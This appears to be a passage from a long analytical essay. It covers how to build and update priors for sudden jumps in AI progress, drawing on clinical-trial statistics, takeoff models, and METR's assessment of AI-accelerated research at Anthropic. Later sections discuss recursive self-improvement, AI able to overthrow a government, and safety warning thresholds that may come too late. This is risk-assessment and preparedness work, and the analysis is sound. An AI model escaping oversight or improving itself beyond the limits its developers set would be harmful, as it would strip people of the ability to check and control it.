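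The remaining check is to simulate new data from the fitted model and see whether they resemble the real data in ways that the fitting did not guarantee. We can do a simple version with the 88 jumps of at least ten years. If we ignore the different lengths of the records, a Gamma distribution with an $\alpha$ of 0.38 reproduces both the average of 2.3 jumps per trend and the 47% of trends with none. It predicts that 37% of trends should have two or more jumps, and AI Impacts found 14 of 38, or 37%. A model with a single rate for all trends predicts 67%.

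The same model would fail a check on how often jumps coincide, because it treats trends as independent. Two records would rarely jump in the same year in simulated data, whereas in the real data single events such as the Pyramid of Djoser moved several records at once. The model would need another level in which one event can affect several trends, and there are only ten large robust events from which to estimate that level.

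## Discounting the history and updating on the new trend

A hierarchical model can turn the historical counts into a prior for an AI trend, but only by assuming that AI belongs to the same class as the technologies counted. Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they use old trials to help interpret a new one. They have developed several ways to rely on past results while they seem relevant and set them aside if new results disagree.

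### From past trials to a prior

Earlier trials have often recorded how patients on a placebo fare, so researchers comparing a drug with a placebo can use those records and give the placebo to fewer new patients. One widely used tool is the meta-analytic-predictive prior, which *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes. Researchers fit a hierarchical model to the earlier trials and use its prediction for a new trial as the prior for the new placebo group, much as in Kaplan's two-stage procedure for nuclear plants.

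*Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from ankylosing spondylitis, a chronic inflammatory disease. In eight earlier trials, 127 of the 513 patients on placebo (25%) responded. To allow for differences between the trials, the researchers used a Beta(11, 32) prior, which has a mean of 26% and carries only as much weight as data from 43 patients. They then gave the drug to 24 new patients and the placebo to just six.

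The hierarchical estimate for performance measures in AI Impacts' data is a prior of the same type. When $s$ is 4, the share of such trends with a large jump has a Beta(1.58, 8.42) distribution, with a mean of 16%. This prior has the weight of ten trends, six from the performance measures on record and four from the average across all kinds of trends.

### Adding a vague component

Any prior based on history will mislead if the new case is different. Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information*, guard against this by mixing the historical prior with a vague one:

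$$p(\theta) = w\,p_{\text{hist}}(\theta) + (1-w)\,p_{\text{vague}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the unknown share of trends that jump, and $w$ is the probability, before any new data, that the history is relevant. Some papers, including the one by Weber and colleagues, use $w$ for the weight on the vague component instead. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) interprets the two components as competing models, one that borrows from the history and one that does not.

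New data update each component in the usual way, and they also update the weight. If the two components gave the observed result $x$ probabilities of $f_{\text{hist}}(x)$ and $f_{\text{vague}}(x)$ in advance, the new weight is:

$$w' = \frac{w\,f_{\text{hist}}(x)}{w\,f_{\text{hist}}(x) + (1-w)\,f_{\text{vague}}(x)}$$

The history therefore gains weight when it predicts the new data better than the vague component does. *Qualify-Then-Borrow* (2026) warns against misreading a weight of 0.8 to mean that the estimate uses 80% of the past data.

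*On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues, 2023) applies this to the spondylitis trial with a $w$ of 0.75. One of the trial's six placebo patients responded. If four had responded, the probability of that result would have been 4.3% under the historical component and 14.3% under a uniform component. The weight on the history would have fallen from 75% to 48%, and the estimated response rate would have been 47%, compared with 31% under the historical prior alone.

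Neuenschwander and colleagues prove that giving an uncertain $w$ its own probability distribution makes no difference for a single unknown share, because only the average value of $w$ affects the estimate. The distribution can matter when several mixtures have the same uncertain weight. For example, if a forecaster has separate mixtures for coding and robotics, and doubts the history for the same reason in both, a surprise in coding should also lower the weight on history for robotics.

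### A starting estimate for AI

Suppose a forecaster considers the history 70% likely to be relevant to a new measure of AI and uses the uniform distribution, Beta(1, 1), as the vague component. The probability of a large jump is the mean of the mixture:

$$0.7 \times 0.158 + 0.3 \times 0.5 \approx 0.26$$

Doubting the history raises the estimate from 16% to 26% because the uniform distribution has a mean of 50%. Expressing doubt this way makes any uncommon event look more likely. The uniform distribution contributes 15 of the 26 percentage points. If correcting for how AI Impacts selected its trends cut the historical mean to 6%, the mixture would still give 19%.

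A forecaster should therefore check what the vague component implies on its own. The uniform distribution implies that, if the history is irrelevant, an AI trend has a 50% chance of making a century of progress at once. Few people would accept that on reflection. A vague component centred on the overall share of 39%, with the weight of only two trends, gives a starting estimate of 23%. One centred on the historical mean leaves the estimate at 16%.

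### Updating on two new trends

Now suppose the forecaster finds two measures of AI outside the 38, with records about as long as the historical ones, and neither has a large jump. The historical component gave this result a probability of 72% (8.42/10 × 9.42/11), and the uniform component gave it 33% (1/2 × 2/3). The weight on the history becomes:

$$w' = \frac{0.7 \times 0.72}{0.7 \times 0.72 + 0.3 \times 0.33} \approx 0.83$$

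The mean of the historical component falls from 16% to 13%, and the mean of the vague component from 50% to 25%. The estimate for the next AI trend drops from 26% to 15%. Most of this drop comes from the vague component, which was already a poor predictor of rare events.

| Large jumps in the two new trends | Weight on history | Estimate from the mixture | Estimate from history alone |
|---|---|---|---|
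| None | 83% | 15% | 13% |
| One | 63% | 32% | 21% |
| Both | 21% | 66% | 30% |

The last row shows the benefit of including the vague component. If both new trends jumped, a forecaster who relied only on the history would still put the chance of a jump in the next trend at 30%, while one who used the mixture would mostly discount the history.

Real AI measures would probably change the estimate less than this. Many have records of only a few years. Trends with a large robust jump had an average chance of 0.2% a year of one occurring, and even at that rate, the chance of seeing none in five years is 99%. The same few models also produce the best results on many AI measures, so two smooth records may provide little more evidence than one. A single full-length record without a large jump would lower the estimate only to 18%.

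### Counting the same evidence twice

Chess ratings and image recognition can't count as the two new trends, because the historical component already uses them. Using them again would lower the estimate from 26% to 15% without any new evidence.

A forecaster who wants to treat chess and image recognition as direct evidence about AI has to remove them from the history first. Of the 36 trends that remain, 15 have a large jump, but none of the four performance measures does. With the same settings, the historical mean rises to 21% and the mixture to 30%. Updating on chess and image recognition then lowers the estimate to 18%, three points higher than if they had been counted twice.

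Someone might also count evidence twice by setting the weight $w$ at 0.7 because AI has progressed smoothly so far, then updating on that same smooth progress. Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, discuss a related practice, centring the vague component on the new trial's own average. It limited errors in their simulations, but they acknowledge that it uses the data twice. It would be hard to defend with two AI trends instead of twenty patients.

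### How vague the vague component should be

Weru and colleagues simulated trials with continuous outcomes, such as a change in blood pressure. The centre of the vague component could greatly affect the error rates, and its spread also mattered. Both effects are easy to calculate for a share of trends. The estimates below keep the weight on the history at 0.7.

| Vague component | Its mean | Starting estimate | After two trends without a large jump |
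|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 50% | 26% | 15% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), Jeffreys | 50% | 26% | 14% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.01) | 50% | 26% | 10% |
| Beta(0.79, 1.21), centred on the overall share | 39% | 23% | 15% |
| Beta(0.32, 1.68), centred on the historical mean | 16% | 16% | 12% |

The third component amounts to a strong opinion that either almost every trend of this kind jumps or almost none does, though it looks like the most modest choice because it counts as only 0.02 of a trend. If one of the two new trends jumped, this component would have given that result a probability of only 1%. The weight on the history would then rise to 98%, compared with 63% under the uniform component, even though the history had not predicted the result especially well. A component can be so vague that the history gains weight over it almost regardless of the data, which statisticians call Lindley's paradox.

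Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025), in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component*, show that the paradox arises from holding $w$ fixed while making the other component vaguer, and that lowering $w$ at the same time avoids it. Their proof for counts does not cover results in which no case or every case has the event, but a forecaster with only a few new trends is most likely to see no jumps.

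Their method for choosing the weight is more useful here. They ask which new result would leave experts evenly split on whether the history is relevant, rather than asking how relevant it is. Suppose a forecaster imagines six new AI trends, three of them with large jumps. With the uniform component and a $w$ of 0.7, that result would lower the weight on the history to 52%, so 0.7 suits someone who would be about evenly split at that point. Someone who would be evenly split after only two jumps should start with a $w$ of 0.47, which gives a starting estimate of 34%.

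### How many cases a prior is worth

A prior's effective sample size is the number of new observations that would carry as much information as the prior does. The historical component is worth ten trends, so after $x$ jumps in $n$ new ones, its mean is:

$$\frac{1.58 + x}{10 + n}$$

Once there are ten new trends, they count as much as the whole historical component. If five of the ten had a large jump, the historical component alone would give a 33% probability of a large jump in the next trend, and the mixture would give 42%. Direct evidence, whether from new trends or from models of AI research, should quickly outweigh a prior this weak.

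Ten is also generous, because it depends on setting $s$ at 4 and treats the six performance measures as independent and as relevant to AI as new AI measures would be. "Quickly" here is measured in cases, though, and a trend with only a few years of records counts as a small fraction of a case.

The mixture carries much less information than ten trends. A Beta distribution with the same mean and variance would count as about 2.3 trends. After two new trends without a large jump, this rises to about 7.3. Two observations add five because they agree with the history, which makes the older cases a more credible guide.

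### Other ways to discount the past

A power prior discounts the past data directly. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* defines it by raising the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. At 0 the old data have no effect, and at 1 they count in full. For $y$ jumps in $n$ past trends and a starting prior of Beta($a$, $b$), a power of $\alpha$ gives:

$$\text{Beta}\big(a+\alpha y,\ \ b+\alpha(n-y)\big)$$

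The old data then count as $\alpha n$ cases. With a uniform starting prior, the six performance measures give an estimate of 12.5% at full strength, 20% at half strength and 50% if the forecaster ignores them. Discounting raises the estimate for a rare event, as the vague component did.

*Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* says the main criticism of this method is that $\alpha$ is hard to choose. A fixed $\alpha$ also doesn't adjust when the history predicts the new data badly, whereas the weight in a mixture does. For technology trends, the larger risk is assuming that the discount corrects bias in the history. With $\alpha = 0.25$, 12 jumps in 38 trends count as 3 in 9.5, which is still 32%. If AI Impacts was more likely to pick trends with jumps, the forecaster has to lower that percentage before applying the discount.

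Exchangeability-nonexchangeability models, which Neuenschwander and others proposed in 2016, allow any group to differ from the rest. Researchers use them in basket trials, which test one drug on several diseases whose patients have the same genetic mutation. In *Incorporating historic information to further improve power when conducting Bayesian information borrowing*, Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2025) explain that each disease's response rate has some prior probability, often 50%, of coming from a distribution it shares with the other diseases. Otherwise, the response rate has its own prior and is estimated without information from the other diseases. The data then update the probability for each disease.

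Of AI Impacts' four kinds of trend, product features are the obvious candidate for being different, since 11 of 16 had a large jump. If they are different, the average for the remaining trends is 4 in 22, and with an $s$ of 4 the estimate for performance measures falls from 16% to 7%. A mixture that allows only AI to be different leaves out this possibility. But with only four kinds, the answer would depend heavily on the starting probabilities.

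The separate prior needs as much care as a vague component. Daniells and colleagues describe a common choice, a normal distribution on the log-odds, centred on a plausible guess $\rho$ with variance $1/\rho + 1/(1-\rho)$. For a guess of 20%, the middle 95% of this prior runs from 0.2% to 97%. Its mean is about 32%, so someone who meant to forecast 20% for a trend treated as separate from the historical cases would actually be forecasting about 32%.

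### Reporting an interval instead

All these methods end in a single probability, which may owe as much to the choice of prior as to the data. In 1996 the statistician Peter Walley proposed an alternative called the imprecise Dirichlet model. For yes-or-no cases, it uses every Beta prior of a given strength $s$ at once and reports the lowest and highest estimates they produce. After $k$ jumps in $n$ trends, these are:

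$$\frac{k}{n+s} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{k+s}{n+s}$$

As in the hierarchical model, $s$ works like a number of extra trends. The lower limit is the estimate if none of them jumped, and the upper limit is the estimate if all of them did. Walley suggested an $s$ of 1 or 2. With no data, the interval runs from 0% to 100%, which represents ignorance better than the 50% estimate from a uniform prior.

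| Data | $s=1$ | $s=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Large jumps in performance measures, 0 of 6 | 0% to 14% | 0% to 25% |
| Large robust jumps in all trends, 12 of 38 | 31% to 33% | 30% to 35% |

The second row looks more precise than it is, because these intervals cover only the effect of the prior. They leave out sampling error, which alone gave a 95% interval of 19% to 48% for the same data, and any doubt about whether the 38 trends are relevant to AI.

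The usual objection to imprecise probabilities is that they can leave a decision undetermined. Suppose an organisation will prepare for a large jump if the probability is above 20%. It will prepare if the interval is 30% to 35%, but an interval of 0% to 25% contains the threshold, so the organisation needs another rule to decide. It will prepare if it acts on the worst case, but not if it acts on the midpoint, 12.5%. When $s$ is 2, the midpoint is the estimate from Laplace's rule, so acting on it amounts to using a single prior.

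Defenders of intervals can reply that the indecision is accurate, because six cases are too few to settle the question. That is a reasonable description of the evidence, and it also shows what further evidence would help. The same approach works for the mixture if the forecaster lets the weight on history range from 0.5 to 0.9 and keeps the uniform component. The starting estimate then lies between 19% and 33%, a range that includes the organisation's threshold. After two full-length AI trends without a large jump, the estimate lies between 14% and 17%, below the threshold, so the organisation can decide not to prepare without agreeing on the weight.

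## Deciding how much weight the number gets in a takeoff forecast

A forecaster with a careful prior still has to decide how much weight to give it against reasoning about AI itself. Researchers have argued about this since at least 2018, and evidence from inside an AI company has recently made the choice more pressing.

### The rate as a starting point and as a rebuttal

In 2018, AI Impacts called the base rate of jumps "extremely low" and used it both as a starting point and to answer some of the eleven arguments it had collected for expecting a jump near AGI. One argument is that intelligence may be simple enough to discover in a single step. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things and jumps are still rare. Another argument is that a machine that takes over a whole job has to match people at every part of it, so it will probably far exceed them at some parts. AI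 Impacts replied that new processes often replace old ones, so if this effect caused large jumps, we would see many of them.

Such replies depend on the claim that jumps are rare, so they became somewhat weaker, along with the starting point, when Grace concluded in 2020 that jumps were more common than she had thought. Other replies don't depend on the rate. For example, one argument for a jump is that humans achieve far more than other apes despite being close relatives, which might mean that a small improvement near human level has enormous effects. AI Impacts answered that evolution does not seem to have been selecting for the things humans are so good at, whereas AI developers could work on them directly and would then build slightly worse versions first.

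In September and October 2021, a group of AI safety researchers argued over how much the history of technology should count. Shah asked the others to suppose that one in twenty past technologies had made a dramatic leap, a figure that did not come from an actual count. Someone with no special knowledge of a new technology should then start with about a 5% chance of such a leap. Shah started there for AI too, seeing nothing specific to AI that justified a large change. Sempere objected that his own sample gave 24% for big jumps, though that figure covers jumps at any time in a field's history, not at one particular point.

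### Reasons to give it weight

Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run Open Philanthropy, used the rate as a check on persuasive stories. Many start-ups have a plausible account of how they will transform an industry, based partly on facts that outsiders can't easily judge. Karnofsky didn't see how to assign a sudden leap in AI a probability above 5% without doing the same for countless start-ups. The investor Peter Thiel had backed several companies with grand plans for physical technology, and as far as Karnofsky knew, none had come close to achieving them.

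Shah treated the rate as a burden of proof. Anyone who argues for a high probability has to find a relevant detail to support it, and until someone does, we use the rate. Suppose a random sentence generator produces the claim that Alice, a real person, has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Most people don't, so we should give the claim a probability below 10%. If we then learn that Alice runs a haunted house every Halloween, the probability should rise a lot.

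Christiano appealed to the jump rate as a default when people disagree about mechanisms. Batteries, solar panels and microscopes improve without a jump nearly every year, so any method that forecasts them well has to predict a year without one. This is a fair point, but such years are weak evidence about how often rare jumps happen. A hundred of them favour a jump rate of 0.1% a year over one of 1% by only about 2.5 to 1.

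History can also inform a forecast without supplying a rate. Richard Ngo, another participant, suggested that it shows how rare great leaps of insight are, and how often people overestimate the difference between a new technology and the old one. A forecaster who considers bridges irrelevant to AI might still accept the second lesson, because it is about how people judge new technologies.

### Objections that the rate is irrelevant

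Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the general rate for technologies told us almost nothing about AGI, because human intelligence has already taken over the world, which shows that intelligence is unusual. He compared using the general rate to standing in a bookshop and worrying that it might not have the book you want because most shops don't sell books. Similarly, if someone in 1800 had learned that a new kind of physics would allow a bomb that could destroy a city, the history of ships and buildings would have been a poor guide to the bomb's maximum power.

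Shah accepted that new physics should change the estimate, but doubted that AGI involved anything comparable. If AGI is an improved version of existing AI, human level is just another point on the curve, like the first bridge longer than ten metres. Since 2021, the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen through many small steps, which supports Shah on this point but doesn't rule out a different kind of system later.

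The payoff-threshold objection is that technical progress can be smooth while its effects on people are abrupt. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that improve gradually until one can reach the next island. It replies that people will pay in advance to reach a valuable threshold. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceeded 500 metres per second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed would jump, but the gun would cost so much more that its value for money would not. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since their power jumped relative to weight but not relative to cost.

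AI Impacts admits that the reply is theoretical. The reply also holds only if manufacturers know where the threshold is, and it accounts for the value to the buyer but not the harm to someone on the next island. A forecaster who cares about military or political effects should therefore give this objection more weight than one who cares about profits.

A related objection is that many measures of AI matter strategically, such as skill at hacking, persuasion or weapons design, and a jump in any of them might be enough. If ten independent measures each have a 1% chance of a large jump in ten years, the chance that at least one jumps is about 10%. But the same few models set the records on most of these measures. If the ten are equivalent to only three independent measures, the chance is about 3%. AI Impacts also argues that an ability important enough to transform the economy should show up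 in some older and broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. The forecaster can then watch the broad measure, although an ability kept secret or used only once might not appear there in time.

The most serious objection concerns AI systems that improve AI, because none of the 38 past technologies did research on itself. AI Impacts considered this in 2018 and replied that feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast and persistent enough to dominate everything else. It said it would change its mind if it saw a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and lasting loop, or quantitative models that predicted very fast growth, which researchers have since built.

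### Forecasts built on mechanisms

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, simulates what happens after AI takes over all of AI research. It assumes that an AI company can then replace each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The supply of computer chips stays constant, so all further progress comes from better software. Each software improvement makes the AI researchers more capable, which helps them improve the software further.

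Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on the time $D$ that software takes to double in efficiency:

$$D_{\text{next}} = D \times 2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}$$

Here $r$ measures the returns to research, and $p$ measures how much extra researchers help when they work in parallel. If $r$ is above one, each doubling takes less time than the one before. For example, with $p$ at 0.3, an $r$ of 1.2 shortens each doubling by about 3%, and an $r$ of 0.8 lengthens it by about 5%. Davidson and Houlden put $r$ between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and let it fall as software approaches its physical limits.

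Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that at least three years of progress will happen within one year, and a 20% chance that at least ten years will. Both figures are conditional on full automation and on nobody pausing to check the results. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

The results depend heavily on a guess about how much automation will initially speed up software progress. Davidson and Houlden assume a speed-up of between 2 and 32 times, with equal probability for each doubling in that range. The evidence for the size of that speed-up includes a survey of just five researchers. Software has supplied about half of recent progress, so fitting three years of overall progress into one year through software alone requires a sixfold speed-up in software, and fitting in ten years requires a twentyfold one. Under their assumption, the initial speed-up has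 a 60% chance of being above six and a 17% chance of being above twenty. The full simulation gives 57% and 18%, so a model in which the pace never changed after the initial speed-up would have given almost the same answers.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its own model, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. It extrapolates the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, then estimates how quickly AI will acquire research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. It also allows for growth in the chip supply. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, got a 26% chance from the model of superintelligence within a year of AI fully automating coding, and 43% within three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% to account for factors the model leaves out, such as AI improving chip production. In January 2026 the group corrected an error in its published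 comparison, and the correction made the forecast takeoff slightly slower.

Neither Davidson and Houlden's model nor the AI Futures Model uses the frequency of past jumps. Davidson and Houlden extrapolate smooth trends and list this as a limitation, because a radical new approach could make progress much faster than their model allows. The AI Futures Model also has no term for a sudden leap. Forecasters who want to include that possibility have to add it separately, which is one legitimate use for a base rate of past jumps.

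A forecast based on mechanisms is not necessarily more reliable than one based on counts. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its April 2025 model had. About two years of the difference came from correcting the estimate of how much AI would help with research before full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo of the same group later moved in the other direction. In December 2025, his median date for AI that could do all of AI research was 2031. In November 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), that such AI was slightly more likely than not to arrive in 2027.

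### Why fast growth may not count as a jump

AI Impacts pointed out in 2018 that an intelligence explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last, though it might feel like one. Its formula for the size of a jump shows how far apart the two events are. If progress runs at $m$ times the earlier rate and $g$ years pass between records, then:

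$$\text{jump} = mg - g = (m-1)\,g$$

| Pace compared with the earlier rate | Size of each jump if records fall monthly | Time between records needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 month | 10 years |
| 3 times | 2 months | 5 years |
| 10 times | 9 months | 13 months |
| 30 times | 2 years 5 months | 4 months |

Even if a company made ten years of progress in one year and published nothing until the end, the jump would be nine years, just too small to count as moderate. Davidson and Houlden think progress can't reach 30 times the recent pace without a radical new approach. Their fastest plausible takeoff could therefore transform the world without producing any jump that AI Impacts would have counted.

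Christiano's views also show that gradual progress can be fast. In 2021 he expected progress in machine learning to become less jumpy as the field grew. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives a one in three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. These views are compatible because the first is about the size of the steps and the second about how quickly they follow one another.

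### Evidence from inside an AI company

The best direct evidence on the feedback loop comes from METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

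Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

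A faster pace is evidence of feedback only if AI caused it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. But much of the evidence METR considered most informative had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of that evidence, so outsiders have to take much of METR's assessment on trust.

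Some people have extrapolated aggressively from this. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), puts the acceleration several months ahead of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*. Cotra's conclusion depends heavily on the acceleration compounding, and one doubling of the pace does not show whether the next will be easier or harder. In the Forethought model, that depends on whether $r$ is above one, and METR's headline estimate doesn't measure $r$.

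Suppose a forecaster takes AI Impacts' remark about feedback loops seriously and starts with a 5% prior that this loop will produce more than three years of progress in one year. Suppose also that METR's finding was 60% likely if such a speedup is coming and 15% likely if it isn't. The finding then multiplies the odds by four, raising the probability from 5% to 17%. If doubts about the redactions and the benchmarks reduce the multiplier to two, the probability rises to about 10%.

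Evidence about AI itself multiplies the odds by the same amount whether the 5% prior came from ten past cases or a thousand. The number of cases affects how much the forecaster should learn from other technologies. If another technology turned out to have had a runaway loop, a prior based on ten cases would rise from 5% to 14%, while one based on a thousand would hardly move. A prior based on a handful of cases is also imprecise. The 5% could easily have been 2% or 15%, so evidence that multiplies the odds by four could give anything from 8% to 41%.

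The same finding should barely change the probability of a large jump. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, a company that sets a record every two months is less than two months ahead of the trend each time, which is about what we would see whether or not a century-sized jump is coming. The historical link between jumps and changes in growth doesn't justify expecting a jump now either, because in this case growth has already sped up without one.

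Patel's own change of mind shows how direct evidence can outweigh a default. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, citing METR's finding and AI's rapid progress in areas where answers are easy to check.

In the debate with Kokotajlo in late November 2026, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, who helped derive the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil said they differed mainly over whether AI could keep improving itself with a fixed supply of chips and data. The debate took place three weeks after METR's report came out, so raising Erdil's 20% because of the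 report would probably count the report twice.

### Combining a base rate with a model

A forecaster who trusts neither the history nor the models completely can average them. One common method averages the log-odds. With a base rate $b$, a model forecast $f$ and a weight $w$ on the base rate:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = w\,\ln\frac{b}{1-b} + (1-w)\,\ln\frac{f}{1-f}$$

The historical base rate of 0.1% a year gives about a 1% chance of a large robust jump in ten years. Suppose a model gives 20% for the same event. The log-odds are −4.60 for the base rate and −1.39 for the model. With one-fifth of the weight on the base rate, the average is −2.03, which is a probability of about 12%. With equal weights, the average is −2.99, or about 5%.

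| Weight on the base rate | Average of the log-odds | Average of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One-fifth | 12% | 16% |
| One-half | 5% | 11% |
| Four-fifths | 2% | 5% |

The last column, which averages the probabilities, is right for someone who thinks either the history or the model is correct and treats the weight as the probability that the history is correct, as in a mixture prior. Averaging the log-odds makes more sense if both figures are imperfect estimates, but it is more sensitive to very low numbers. For example, AI Impacts' other annual rate, 0.02%, gives 0.2% over ten years. Using 0.2% instead of 1% lowers the one-fifth result from 12% to 9% and the equal-weight result from 5% to 2%, but changes the averages of the probabilities by less than half a percentage point.

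No formula determines the weight. The base rate should get more weight when the model depends on guesses that nobody can check, and less when the model uses direct measurements of AI. It should also get less if the person making the model forecast has already allowed for how rarely technologies leap, because that rarity would otherwise be counted twice. A weight of one-fifth seems reasonable for an event that the models describe well, but the base rate should get considerably more for a sudden leap, which the models leave out.

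Both figures must refer to the same event, or the result is meaningless. The forecasts people quote in the takeoff debate rarely do.

| Source of the forecast | Event | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical rate | A large robust jump in ten years | None | 1% |
| Forethought | At least ten years of progress in one year | AI has fully automated AI research | 20% |
| AI Futures Model, with Eli Lifland's settings | Superintelligence within a year | AI has fully automated coding | 26% |
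| Erdil | AI better than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion, before 2029 | None | 20% |
| Christiano | AI able to overthrow the government within a year | Nobody slows down | 33% |

The forecaster has to convert one of the forecasts before averaging the 1% with any other figure in this table. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within ten years, and Forethought's 20% applies if it does. Suppose also that that much progress has a 10% chance of appearing in the public record in one step of at least ten years, perhaps because a company held back its models. The chance of a jump by this route is then 60% × 20% × 10%, or 1.2%. AI Impacts counted 20 robust jumps of at least ten years and 14 of at least a hundred, so the matching historical figure is 1% × 20/14, or about 1.4%.

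The apparent conflict between 1% and 20% is gone, and the weight now hardly matters. The 60% and the 10% are guesses, and the calculation leaves out jumps that happen for other reasons, such as a new kind of AI. But it shows that someone can expect a very fast takeoff and still agree with the historical rate of jumps.

The conversion is harder in the other direction. Finding a historical base rate for the forecast of ten years of progress in one year would require going back through the 38 trends and counting how often a technology advanced ten times as fast as before for a whole year. Until someone does this, averaging that forecast with 1% would make takeoff look slower than either the models or the history supports.

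### Which decisions the number would change

Estimating the probability more precisely is worthwhile only if it could change what somebody does. For an organisation preparing for a large jump, a measure is worth taking if the probability of the jump is higher than the measure's cost divided by the loss it would avert if the jump happened. The figures below are invented, with the total loss from a jump without any preparation set at 100.

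| Measure | Cost | Loss averted if there is a jump | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an emergency plan and rehearsing it | 0.5 | 50 | 1% |
| Keeping a team ready to test a surprising new model within days | 3 | 60 | 5% |
| Moving half the research budget to work that pays off only after a jump | 14 | 70 | 20% |
| Halting development until better safeguards exist | 40 | 80 | 50% |

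At 2% the organisation should only write the plan. At 10% it should also keep the team, and at 30% it should move the budget as well. None of these probabilities justifies a halt on its own, though the risk from fast growth without a jump might. The choice between 12% and 16% in the previous table doesn't affect any of these decisions, so the organisation doesn't need to settle how to average its forecasts. The choice between 2% and 12% does matter, because the team is worth its cost at 12% but not at 2%.

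Erdil and Kokotajlo applied much the same test to their own disagreement. They concluded that the gap between about 20% and more than 50% was not huge, and that society needs a workable plan for very powerful AI in either case. They still disagreed about pausing AI development, which Erdil considered premature.

The probability of a jump also affects when preparations have to be ready. If progress is continuous, an organisation can wait for a warning sign before taking its most expensive measures. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup. A jump may leave no time to respond to a warning sign, so the measures have to be ready beforehand. Relying mainly on warning signs is defensible if the chance of a jump is 2%, but reckless if it is 30%.

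Warning signs can also come too late without a jump. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out almost four months later. METR's investigation alone took eleven weeks. If progress were three times as fast as before, those weeks would bring almost eight months of progress at the old rate. If it were ten times as fast, they would bring two years. An organisation that gives a jump only a 2% probability but takes the Forethought model seriously therefore needs either a much faster way to measure progress or safeguards in place before the warning comes.
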